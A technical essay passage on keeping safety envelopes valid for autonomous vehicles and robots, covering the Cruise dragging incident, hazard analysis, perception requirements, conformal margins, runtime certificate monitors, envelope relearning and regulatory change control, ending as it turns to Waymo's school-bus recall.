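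This is a serious problem for any method that treats surprises one at a time, but less so for a limit tied to the harm itself. There may be thousands of ways for a person to end up under a car, but a rule that the car must stay put until somebody has looked covers them all, provided the car detects the contact. Koopman's remedies are similarly general. Besides remote confirmation, he proposes keeping a safety driver in the car, arguing that one could have prevented the dragging and that Cruise had probably removed its safety drivers too early.

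Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, proposes provisional limits for systems whose dynamics are too poorly understood to support proofs. His example of a proved envelope is RSS, which leaves a learned driving policy unrestricted within its limits. At the other extreme is a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which limits how far a price may move. It needs no model of the market but gives much weaker assurance. Manheim's dynamic safety envelope lies between the two. Software watches for unusual changes, and people revise the limits at their own pace because machines act too fast for people to approve each decision.

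Manheim's example is a program that bans propaganda accounts and keeps learning from live data. An opponent could craft messages that teach it to ban innocent users. Manheim would add a change-point detector, which tests whether the statistics of a data stream have shifted. If the detector finds a shift, the program either stops or excludes the new data from its training until someone reviews them. An industry consortium or a regulator, rather than the operator, could set the limits.

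The proposal looks useful but slow when applied to Cruise. A precautionary rule that cars stay put after any contact with a person could have been in force within a day or so. But Cruise took about three weeks to review the problem and paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, after California suspended its permit. A change-point detector might not have led anyone to act sooner, because one collision hardly changes a fleet's statistics. Manheim calls the proposal essentially a stopgap, and in 2018 he knew of no system that used it.

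### Checking one route against the other

If hazard lists and records have different gaps, engineers can use each to search for what the other lacks. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a radiotherapy department that tried this with its incident reports. Two safety officers dealt with the immediate problem in each report. Another, trained in FMEA, checked whether reports of new issues were relevant to the risk assessment and whether the hazard database already contained the failure.

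Engineers can also run the check in the other direction, by searching the records for moments when each listed hazard nearly happened. A search for "speeds up while a pedestrian is in the lane" would have identified Cruise's uneventful crossings as evidence of a risky habit. A search for "moves off after a collision before anyone has looked" might have revealed the pull-over problem in the record of a harmless collision. Neither search can find a danger that is absent from both the list and the records.

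Statisticians can estimate how much is absent from both. One method comes from counting wild animals. In the collision-avoidance example, STPA found 13 of FMEA's 21 hazards, or 62 per cent. If STPA finds every hazard with the same probability, its 22 hazards are about 62 per cent of the total, which would then be

21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 35.5.

The two methods found 30 hazards, so about five or six would remain. But both methods tend to find the obvious hazards, so STPA's true success rate is below 62 per cent and more hazards remain. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum.

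The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen, using a single log of events. It is the share of logged events whose kind occurs exactly once, because only those events would be of a new kind to someone who had seen the rest of the log. In the invented world with 10,000 kinds of surprise, about 99 of the first 100 events would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99 per cent. With ten kinds, it would be close to zero. Engineers can use the estimate to tell which of the two worlds they are in, but not to list the missing kinds.

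The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the logged driving and that somebody notices and records every surprise. It measures how often new kinds of event occur, not how dangerous they are. It also depends on how people sort the events. The accident of 2 October was one of five that NHTSA counted as collisions with a pedestrian, but it was presumably the first in which a person thrown by another car ended up under the self-driving car. For drawing an envelope, it may be most useful to sort events by the response that would have been safe, because a new kind of event requires a new limit only if the existing limits would lead the car to respond wrongly.

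## Whether the system can tell that it is inside its envelope

A good rule doesn't help if the car misjudges its situation, as the Cruise robotaxi did when its software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. Limits such as a following distance apply to true distances and speeds, but a car with learned perception has only estimates of them. Engineers who prove such limits often assume accurate measurements, which the builders of perception networks can rarely guarantee, so somebody has to work out how much error the envelope can tolerate.

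### Working back from the envelope to the network

In symbols, Rueß and Burton's requirement on the perception network is

perception(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S),

where wp(controller)(S), the weakest precondition, is the set of acceptable reports, meaning those that lead the controller to keep the car in the envelope S.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. Its controller makes a decision ten times a second. It brakes fully if the reported distance is less than 27 metres, which is the stopping distance plus the 2 metres the car covers before the next decision. Otherwise it holds the speed. If the true distance is 26 metres, the car has to brake now. Any report below 27 metres is acceptable, even one of 5 metres, but a report of 28 metres takes the car out of S. If the true distance is 60 metres, even a report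 of 200 metres is harmless, because the car will still have 58 metres left at the next decision. The size of an error therefore doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. The acceptable reports also depend on the true situation, which the short notation leaves out.

The condition for the whole loop goes back one more step. The set wp(perception)(wp(controller)(S)) contains the real situations in which the network gives an acceptable report. Every situation in the envelope has to be one of these, so the correct condition is

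S ⊆ wp(perception)(wp(controller)(S)).

Rueß and Burton print this inclusion the other way round, with S on the right. A network that always reports 200 metres of clear road would satisfy their version. At 20 metres per second, the car would still be inside S at the next decision if it started 27 metres or more from the wall. All of those situations belong to S, so the printed condition holds, even though the car never brakes and so hits the wall. The correct condition rules this network out because S also contains the situations between 25 and 27 metres, where the car has to brake.

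Their condition for updating the controller has the same slip. It requires the old set of acceptable reports to contain the new set. The new set should contain the old one, because an old guarantee about perception remains sufficient if the new controller accepts every report that the old one accepted.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, computed a requirement of this kind for TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They assumed that the estimates could be arbitrarily wrong and used a model of the controller and the aircraft to work out which ones could take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn it by more than 35 degrees. The network has nine possible answers, each combining one of three position ranges with one of three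 heading ranges. When the aircraft is well to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable. Two of those three are wrong but harmless, because they also make the controller turn left.

A requirement like this gives developers a better test than plain accuracy, because it ignores errors that don't matter. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same principle to driving and rates even a severe error as low-risk if it doesn't affect the safety of the planned motion.

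The requirement is harder to use as a monitor during operation, because checking it requires the true position, which the network is there to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a second monitor that uses only the sequence of estimates and aborts whenever it can't rule out danger. In their model, this monitor keeps the aircraft safe however bad the network is. But the probability that it aborts approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. If the chance of aborting were 1 per cent at each step, for example, the chance of having aborted would reach 63 per cent after 100 steps. The network's errors were also common. In the published error rates, which come from 11,108 images, when an aircraft was well to the left of the centreline, the network estimated that it was near the middle 68 per cent of the time.

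The scheme needs a point between perception and control where engineers can state a requirement. End-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions, have no obvious such point. According to *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (Delcore, 2026), the safety of these systems degrades unpredictably when bad weather, distorted images or failed sensors impair perception, and existing assessment methods don't capture how the impairment propagates to driving decisions.

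### A road the car cannot measure

The following distance RSS requires depends partly on how hard both cars can brake, so even perfect detection of every vehicle would not be enough to calculate it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list factors that can change braking ability, including worn or overheated brakes, tyre pressure, bends, slopes and ice. Two cars on the same stretch of road may also have different grip. For example, the one in front may brake on a cleared track through the snow while the one behind, slightly to the side, is on ice.

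On a downhill slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, a car can brake with at most g(μ cos θ − sin θ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. On ice with μ = 0.1 and a slope of 5 per cent, this is only 0.05g. Koopman and colleagues calculate RSS distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a possible acceleration of 0.3g during that time and a front car that may brake at 1g. The rear car covers 12.9 metres before it brakes, and the front car needs 31.9 metres to stop. The rest depends on the rear car's brakes:

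- At 0.6g it needs 59.5 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres.
- At 0.05g it needs 714.3 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 695.3 metres.

On a 10 per cent slope with the same ice, the car couldn't slow down at all, so no distance would be safe. If every car always kept the larger gap, a motorway lane would carry about 130 cars an hour instead of about 2,000.

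Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, such as flat dry road or icy hills. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The car can also use prior expectations. For instance, it can choose a cautious region before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. Koopman and colleagues prefer this approach to putting probability distributions into the formula, which would give up much of the benefit of a proof.

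This separates what engineers can prove from what the car has to infer, which makes the safety argument easier to review. Safety still depends just as much on the inference being correct. A car that selects "dry road" on the icy slope will keep a distance of 40 metres when it needs 695. Koopman and colleagues accept that separate regions are useful only if the car can tell them apart, and suggest that it might test its brakes from time to time. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

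### Replacing a hard limit with an accepted risk

The requirement on perception covers every situation in S. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that any learned model for a real application can be perfect, because failures are too easy to find. They argue for statistical guarantees that engineers can carry over from the component to the whole system. Rueß and Burton outline the calculation for a system in which only perception can cause failure. The probability of a system failure is then the probability that perception breaks its requirement times the probability that such a breach leads to harm. With invented values of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the result is 1 in a million.

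*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS to cars with uncertain perception. RSS would give a car one definite envelope if the car knew everything about its surroundings, but uncertain perception makes the required envelope uncertain too. The method therefore chooses an envelope large enough to keep the probability that the car needs a larger one below a chosen threshold.

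In the earlier RSS example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the safe distance is 56.5 metres. Suppose the rear car knows the gap and its own speed exactly but measures the front car's speed with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 2 metres per second. If the front car is slower than measured, it will stop in a shorter distance, so the rear car needs a larger gap.

| Accepted probability that the distance is too short | Distance to keep |
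|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 64.0 m |
| 0.1 per cent | 69.6 m |
| 1 in a million | 74.6 m |
| None | 81.5 m |

The last row treats the front car as stationary because a Gaussian error has no upper limit. Accepting a tiny risk shortens the required gap by 7 metres.

Bernhard and colleagues compared their method with several other safety architectures in a simulated motorway merge. They found that engineers can use it to trade safety against performance by choosing the risk level, given the amount of perception uncertainty. The comparison covered only one kind of simulated traffic, and it can't establish which risk level is right.

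Supporters can point to studies, cited in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, in which people driving in dense traffic balance safety and efficiency by accepting some risk of violating the safety envelope. A breach is also much less serious than a crash, which would happen only if the front car braked hard at just that moment. Still, an accepted probability must specify the period it covers. At ten decisions a second, a threshold of 0.1 per cent per decision would allow an average of one breach every 100 seconds. Results for the smallest thresholds also depend on the shape of the error distribution far from its centre, where there are hardly any measurements. The figure of 74.6 metres holds only if errors of 9.5 metres per second are as rare as a Gaussian distribution implies.

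### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction can set a margin for perception error as well as the threshold for an anomaly alarm, and it doesn't assume that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Engineers compare the network's estimates with accurate reference measurements and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With n errors and a permitted failure rate α, they use the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

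Suppose that in nine test readings the network overestimated the distance to the car ahead by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5 metres. For α = 0.2 the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 1.2 metres. If the network then outputs 30 metres, the car uses 28.8 metres. A tenth error has at least an 80 per cent chance of being no larger than the eighth, by the same ranking argument as for alarms. For 90 per cent the margin is 2.5 metres. Nine readings are too few to give any margin for 95 per cent, which requires at least 19.

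Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the same idea for a shield. Their network returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. In a study of a taxiing aircraft, unsafe states were less likely with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

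A guarantee for each reading is weaker than one for a whole journey. If each reading has an 80 per cent chance of falling within the margin, ten independent readings will all fall within it only 11 per cent of the time. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore enlarges each obstacle by an error bound that covers a whole manoeuvre of fixed length. The machine then has a probability of at most α of hitting the obstacle during the manoeuvre.

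The guarantee is also an average over situations. If one reading in five comes from fog, a margin that fails on every foggy reading but holds on all the others still meets an 80 per cent guarantee. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that follow a leader by sight. Their perception errors depend strongly on the formation, so the method adapts the margin to the formation.

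### When conditions shift

The ranking argument works only if the new error comes from the same conditions as the old ones. Suppose the nine readings were taken on clear days, and fog doubles every error. The margin of 1.2 metres then covers only six of the nine doubled errors, or 67 per cent instead of 80, and nothing in the calculation reveals the change.

The safety system can itself cause a shift. Scarbro and colleagues explain that the guarantee would follow easily if the calibration images came from the same mix of situations the aircraft meets under the shield. But the shield changes the aircraft's route and therefore the images its camera takes. Engineers could collect new images with the shield switched on, but the new margin calibrated on them would change the route again.

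Adaptive conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues used for a simulated racing car, can correct a margin when conditions change, but it requires the size of each error. A forecast of where the car will be in half a second can be checked half a second later, but an estimate of the distance to a pedestrian can be checked only if another, better sensor measures that distance. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) instead adapts the margin when the measurements look unlike the training data. That should help in fog, but less with errors on images that look ordinary.

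A margin around an estimate does not cover an object that the network has missed completely. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats failed detections separately from noisy estimates. It models the probability of detecting a dangerous area from each relative position and limits how fast the robot may proceed according to how many observations it has made. If the network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an obstacle in each image, and its misses are independent, it will miss the obstacle in three images in a row only once in 1,000 cases. But misses in successive images of the same scene are hardly independent. A network that misses a person in dark clothes at night in one image may well miss them in all three.

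### What caution costs

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) provides some of the most detailed measurements of the trade-off. It uses a perception contract, which states the range of outputs that the network may produce in each true state. The contract must satisfy conformance, meaning that the network's real outputs stay within the range, and correctness, meaning that the controller keeps the car safe for every output in the range. The controller can't observe the car's true state, so the method reverses the contract to find every state that could have produced the current output. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states. If the true state is always among them, the car provably stays in its invariant set.

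Miao and colleagues learned the reversed contract from 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs, then tested it on simulated cars that had to follow another vehicle and stay in lane. The 54 test scenarios combined three tracks, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception, but with the real networks only the nine in clear weather did, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. With the correction, 33 of those 45 ended safely. The set of possible states contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time on separate test data, and they traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when the set did not contain it.

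Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three steering controllers and none with another, although the cameras, networks and weather were the same. This is consistent with the requirement on perception depending on the controller, and it suggests that a more tolerant controller can sometimes substitute for a better network.

The corrected car was only slightly slower than one with perfect perception, taking an average of 2.8 per cent longer over the 33 rescued scenarios. In clear weather, where the uncorrected car was already safe, the corrected one took between 1.0 and 4.6 per cent longer than with perfect perception. These averages leave out the scenarios that the correction failed to rescue, and a set wide enough to rescue those too would probably have slowed the car more. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a related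 method to land a real quadcopter safely with a learned set of possible errors, while the same task failed without that set.

In tight spaces, extra caution can stop a machine. If a robot 60 centimetres wide has to pass through a doorway 1 metre wide, it has 20 centimetres to spare on each side, so a position margin of 25 centimetres blocks it. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) describes such deadlocks in narrow passages where a safe path exists, and proposes a less conservative filter. Scarbro and colleagues' shield can also reach "stuck" states in which it permits no action. They suggest handing control back to a person at that point, which is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft with a pilot on board but not for an empty car in traffic.

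Slowing down is often a better response to uncertainty than keeping a larger distance. On the icy slope, a car needs 637 metres to brake to a stop from 90 km/h, but only 31 metres from 20 km/h. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a new vehicle might at first stay below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, and that engineers could then raise the limit for one small region at a time as they validate each one.

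## Keeping an envelope valid as the system and its surroundings change

A manufacturer that raises a new car's speed limit one region at a time is deliberately changing the car's envelope, but other changes happen whether or not anyone plans them. Rueß and Burton argue that operating contexts, system behaviour and ideas of acceptable risk all keep evolving, so engineers must keep adapting the envelope. A highly autonomous system may have to maintain its own envelope, possibly by analysing risks while it runs.

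A system's behaviour can change because engineers retrain a component, or because the machine wears, receives new parts or carries a heavier load. The table separates retraining from physical changes because they invalidate different things.

| What changes | What lapses in an envelope of safe states | What lapses in an envelope of normal states |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain a network | Evidence that the network meets its requirement. The boundary stands if neither the monitor nor the fallback uses the network. | Ranges recorded from the old network's outputs or neurons. Relations among physical sensors mostly stand. |
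| The machine wears or carries a new load | Numbers in the equations, such as braking strength, and therefore the boundary | Relations among the sensors |
| The surroundings change | Assumptions about other people, the list of hazards, and the evidence about perception | Recorded ranges and relations |
| People accept less risk | The definition of harm and the margins. The equations and measurements stand. | Nothing, because the records never showed what was acceptable |

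Worn brakes show how the two kinds of envelope can complement each other. If braking strength falls from 8 to 6 m/s², the highest safe speed at 10 metres from a wall falls from 12.6 to about 11 m/s, but an envelope calculated with the old figure still allows 12.6 m/s. A monitor trained on normal operation may detect the wear, because the usual relation between brake pressure and deceleration no longer holds, but it can't calculate the new safe speed.

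A stricter view of risk can change the envelope even when the physics stays the same. Suppose a site owner decides that a driverless truck must never come within 5 metres of the wall. The engineers have to recalculate the boundary as if the wall stood 5 metres closer, because deleting the newly forbidden states from the old envelope would leave a set that is not invariant. For example, a truck 6 metres away at 9 metres per second needs 5.1 metres to stop with good brakes. That state was inside the old envelope and would remain after the deletion, but the truck would end up less than a metre from the wall.

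### Reusing the old argument after an update

A company that updates its software several times a year will want to keep as much of its old safety argument as it can. Suppose engineers have shown that the perception network gives only reports that the controller can handle safely:

perception(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S),

where the right-hand side is the set of acceptable reports defined in the previous section. They then replace the controller with a new one, controller′. The evidence about perception carries over if

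wp(controller)(S) ⊆ wp(controller′)(S),

which means that the new controller accepts every report that the old one accepted.

The reversed inclusion that Rueß and Burton print is not enough. Under it, perception(S) and wp(controller′)(S) both lie inside wp(controller)(S), but perception(S) may not lie inside wp(controller′)(S). If no report is acceptable for controller′, then wp(controller′)(S) is empty and controller′ would still satisfy the inclusion.

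A less extreme example is the braking car from the previous section, which at 20 metres per second has to brake once the wall is less than 27 metres away. Suppose the old controller brakes whenever the reported distance is below 30 metres, and the engineers have shown that the network never overestimates by more than 3 metres. The car therefore brakes in time, because the reported distance is below 30 metres whenever the true distance is below 27.

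The engineers now lower the threshold to 28 metres to reduce needless braking. The new controller accepts fewer reports than the old one, so the printed condition holds. But if the true distance is 26 metres and the network reports 29, the new controller doesn't brake. A tenth of a second later the car is 24 metres from the wall, and it hits the wall at 4 metres per second despite full braking. A threshold of 32 metres would have satisfied the correct condition. The car would brake earlier than necessary, which the rule allows.

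The rule covers a new controller with the same network and the same S. If the engineers retrain the network, they need new evidence about its reports. Better average accuracy is not enough, because a network with smaller errors almost everywhere might still overestimate by 4 metres in one situation that the old network handled well. If S changes, both sides of the original condition change, so the engineers have to recheck the condition even if S has only shrunk.

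### Proving a new network without starting again

For some networks, engineers can get this new evidence by proof. A complete verifier determines whether a network has a stated property for every input in a region, for instance that a small disturbance never changes its answer. Many networks consist of neurons that either pass their input on or output zero. A verifier can split the problem into cases by which of the two each neuron does, and settle whole groups of cases at once. It has to settle most of them in groups, because a network with 300 such neurons has about 10⁹⁰ cases.

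Developers often modify a deployed network slightly to make it faster or more accurate, and verifiers then usually start again from the beginning. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the way the verifier split the problem for the old network, since the same splits tend to be useful for a similar network. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than starting afresh for difficult image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for networks from ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X.

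*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that reuses earlier work to answer new questions about the same network. The verifier records combinations of neuron phases it has found impossible. These remain impossible for any narrower version of the question, such as one about a smaller region of inputs. The method was up to 1.9 times faster on three kinds of task. It might therefore help when engineers tighten an envelope around an unchanged network, although the experiments did not test this use.

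These savings are useful but modest. A verifier that runs two to four times faster shortens proofs that were already possible, but the speedup makes little difference if the verifier can't handle a large camera network at all. A quick proof that the new network meets the old requirement is also no help if that requirement was wrong.

### Detecting that a certificate no longer holds

Engineers know when they have updated something, but brakes wear and surroundings change without notice, so the system also needs a way to detect that an old guarantee no longer holds. The monitors that Strauss and Mitsch derived from a verified model do this by checking for changes that the model rules out. This is difficult when the motion is partly random, because a single surprising movement may be due to chance. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*,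 instead accumulate evidence over many steps, and their method needs no model of the machine.

Their barrier certificate B has the opposite sign from the barrier function h described earlier. It is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and it must satisfy the drift condition

E[B(next state) | current state] ≤ B(current state),

which means that B does not rise on average. The chance of ever leaving the safe set is then at most the starting value of B. The reason is the same as for a gambler who starts with £5 and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 5 per cent.

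In the simplest of the paper's examples, the state x is safe between −1 and 1 and moves to (0.5 + 1.5ξ)·x·(1 − x²), where ξ is a random number between −1 and 1. The function B = x² satisfies the condition. The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From x = 0.4, where B is 0.16, the state therefore stays safe for ever with probability at least 84 per cent. For a real robot, B is usually a neural network fitted to samples, and nobody has proved that it satisfies the condition everywhere. Even if B does satisfy the condition, it may stop doing so when the machine changes.

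The monitor bets against the certificate at each step. It chooses a stake λ ≥ 0 before the step, then measures the change δ in B and calculates an evidence factor of 1 + λδ. It multiplies these factors together to get the total evidence M, which starts at 1, and raises an alarm if M reaches 1/α. If the drift condition holds, δ is zero or negative on average, so M does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising an alarm is then at most α.

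With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. If λ is 2 and B rises by 0.1 at every step, each factor is 1.2. M is 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, when the alarm sounds. Because the guarantee includes the word "ever", the monitor can check M after every step. If engineers instead repeated an ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate after every new measurement, they would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

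The example shows only the arithmetic, because seventeen rises of 0.1 would add 1.7 to B, and B need only be 1 outside the safe set. The stake also must not exceed 1/B, since a sharp fall in B could otherwise make the evidence negative. With this cap, if B only rises, M can't exceed the current value of B divided by its starting value. A machine that starts at B = 0.1 and moves steadily to the edge of the safe set, where B is 1, therefore leaves with M at 10 or less and no alarm. This is statistically sound, because the certificate guaranteed only a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, and one departure is weak evidence against that.

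When B rises and falls repeatedly, evidence can grow further if the monitor bets mainly on the rises. Cao and colleagues therefore set λ from recent changes in B and bet nothing when those changes add up to a fall. They compared this adaptive method with always staking the maximum, 1/B, in simulations with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. With α at 5 per cent and valid certificates, no starting state had an alarm rate above 5 per cent under either method. They then made a valid certificate invalid by adding a disturbance a quarter of the way through each run. The alarm rate now exceeded 5 per cent for 82 per cent of the starting states under the adaptive method, compared with 18 per cent under the maximum stake.

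None of the million disturbed runs left the safe set, but 47 per cent raised an alarm when the threshold was stricter early in the run. These alarms were correct, because the certificate had stopped being valid. Runs can also leave the safe set without a timely alarm. In another system, whose certificate was faulty from the start, 43 per cent of runs left the safe set, and stopping at the alarm reduced this only to 23 per cent. An operator should stop relying on the guarantee when an alarm sounds, but should not assume that the next few seconds are safe when there is no alarm.

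### A robot arm with rotated commands

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements). In simulation, it had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The robot's hand counted as unsafe if it left a box around the workspace. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. An alarm made the arm stop and lock its brakes. The table covers 180 faulty runs.

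| | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Corrected commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand left the box | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Robot completed the task | 12 | 10 | 101 |

The stop prevented about three quarters of the departures. In one run with reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154, and without a stop the hand would have left the box 2.6 seconds later, at step 206. In many of the missed cases, the hand left within 35 to 39 steps, under two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated.

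The alarm sounded in 137 runs, so at least 54 of them would not have ended outside the box. It never sounded in the 30 runs without a fault. The researchers had lowered the threshold early in each run to catch fast failures, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. With the ordinary constant threshold, 40 faulty runs left the box instead of 19.

Two features of the test favoured the monitor. Its certificate used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the positions of the objects, which a real robot would have to estimate. A robot arm is also usually safe when it stops, unlike an aircraft or a car in fast traffic. The guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent in a single run, so 100 runs could produce five false alarms on average. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 100 runs to 5 per cent, engineers would have to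 raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000, which would make the monitor react more slowly.

The last column of the table shows the benefit of repair. The researchers used a few more runs with each fault to estimate how commands moved the hand, then used that estimate to correct the commands. This method suits a rotation, which has an exact inverse, better than it would suit a network that no longer recognises bottles.

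### When the new normal is wrong

After an alarm, the simplest remedy is to collect new data and learn the envelope again. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this for a vehicle that learned its envelope on a road and then drives on sand or with a heavy payload. Their algorithm is fast enough to learn new modes while the vehicle is running. But they suggest relearning only when one can be sure that the system is not under attack during the learning.

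Their algorithm shows why the condition is necessary. It widens an envelope to include any sample that falls outside it by up to 10 per cent of its width. In the earlier example with a speed sensor and an accelerometer, the bounds were −0.1 and 0.1, and a falsified reading of −2.0 raised an alarm. If the vehicle kept learning during operation, an attacker could send a value just outside the lower bound, wait for the envelope to widen, and repeat. Each step would widen the envelope by 10 per cent, so it would accept −2.0 after 25 samples, or two and a half seconds at ten samples a second.

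A faster attack is also possible. When three samples in a row lie further outside the envelope, the algorithm learns a new mode from the next 20. An attacker who held a false reading steady for a little over two seconds could therefore have it accepted as a new mode of normal operation. Tiwari and colleagues avoided both problems in their experiments by keeping the envelope fixed after training.

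A fixed envelope can miss a false signal that changes slowly enough. If a falsified position drifts by 1 centimetre every tenth of a second, each change may be too small to distinguish from noise, but after ten minutes the error is 60 metres. Tiwari and colleagues expected relations measured over longer intervals to reveal such drift. They tried only simple drifting attacks, which their monitor detected about as well as constant offsets, so the harder case of drift hidden by noise remains untested.

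Ordinary wear can move a relearned envelope just as far. Suppose a car relearns its normal braking every month, and each month its brakes lose 2 per cent of their remaining strength. No single month looks unusual, but after two years the deceleration has fallen from 8 to about 4.9 m/s², and stopping from 20 metres per second takes 41 metres instead of 25. An envelope of safe states handles this better if the software feeds the measured deceleration into a proved formula, because the required distance then grows as the brakes weaken. An envelope of normal states has no such formula, so it shifts to match the new data.

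Engineers can reduce the danger by comparing each new envelope with the original as well as with the last one, and by setting absolute limits that relearning can't change. They also need independent evidence that the new data are sound, such as a brake test or a position fix from a landmark. The monitor can't provide this evidence, because its alarm shows only that the data don't fit the existing envelope.

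The absence of alarms after relearning is also weak evidence of success, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm rate below the limit does not prove that a certificate is valid. In two of their simulated systems, alarms fell to zero after they retrained the certificate, in one case together with the controller. In the system that had been leaving its safe set, departures also fell from 43 per cent to 0.04 per cent, which is good evidence that the repair worked. In the other system, no run had ever left the safe set, so the lack of alarms alone can't show whether the new certificate is valid or merely hard to contradict.

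### Who approves a change

Somebody therefore has to decide which changes a system may make by itself. Rueß and Burton point out that current safety standards expect engineers to completely specify and verify the correct behaviour before operation, so it is unclear how the standards apply to a system that keeps adapting. Engineers often write an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In a dynamic assurance case, engineers or software update the argument with new evidence as the system changes.

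Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, classify adaptations by what they demand of the assurance case. The examples from driving are illustrations:

- **Type 0** doesn't affect safety, for instance a change to the cabin temperature.
- **Type I** selects from a fixed list of options, each of which engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions. A car might choose between two verified braking profiles.
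- **Type II** also selects from a fixed list, but an option may be safe only in certain conditions. Before a car switches to its shorter dry-road following distance, it has to add evidence to the assurance case that the road is dry.
- **Type III** creates options that nobody could check in advance, such as a controller that the car has just retrained. The system has to assess them during operation.

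Diemert and Weber extend STPA to cover the software that makes the changes as well as the machine it adjusts. Other hazard analyses of adaptive systems tend to leave this software out, although it could, for example, set a car's brakes too weakly for the conditions. The classification helps with design because it shows how much work flexibility adds. If a company can turn a Type III change into Type II by testing candidate networks before release, it moves most of that work to a stage when mistakes do little harm.

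An assurance case also needs a way to show when one of its claims has become false. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products first published in 2020, does this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. For the claim "the car stays stopped for school buses", the measurement could be the number of times a car moves off too early per 10,000 encounters. If the number exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to act, even if no child was near the car. Such an indicator can reveal a problem long before accident statistics do, but only if somebody chose the right claim to measure.

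The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the modifications it intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application if it follows the protocol. Congress created the legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024.

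For an artificial pancreas, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the glucose forecast every six months if the new version keeps test patients' glucose between 60 and 180 milligrams per decilitre at least as often as the old one. A change outside the plan, such as extending the device to young children, would normally require a new review. The plan helps safety mainly because the maker has to fix the acceptance test before it sees the new data, so it can't redefine a bad result as normal. The plan is less useful for unexpected changes.

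### Waymo and the school buses

The recent history of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how hard it is to keep a safety envelope valid. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what went wrong.

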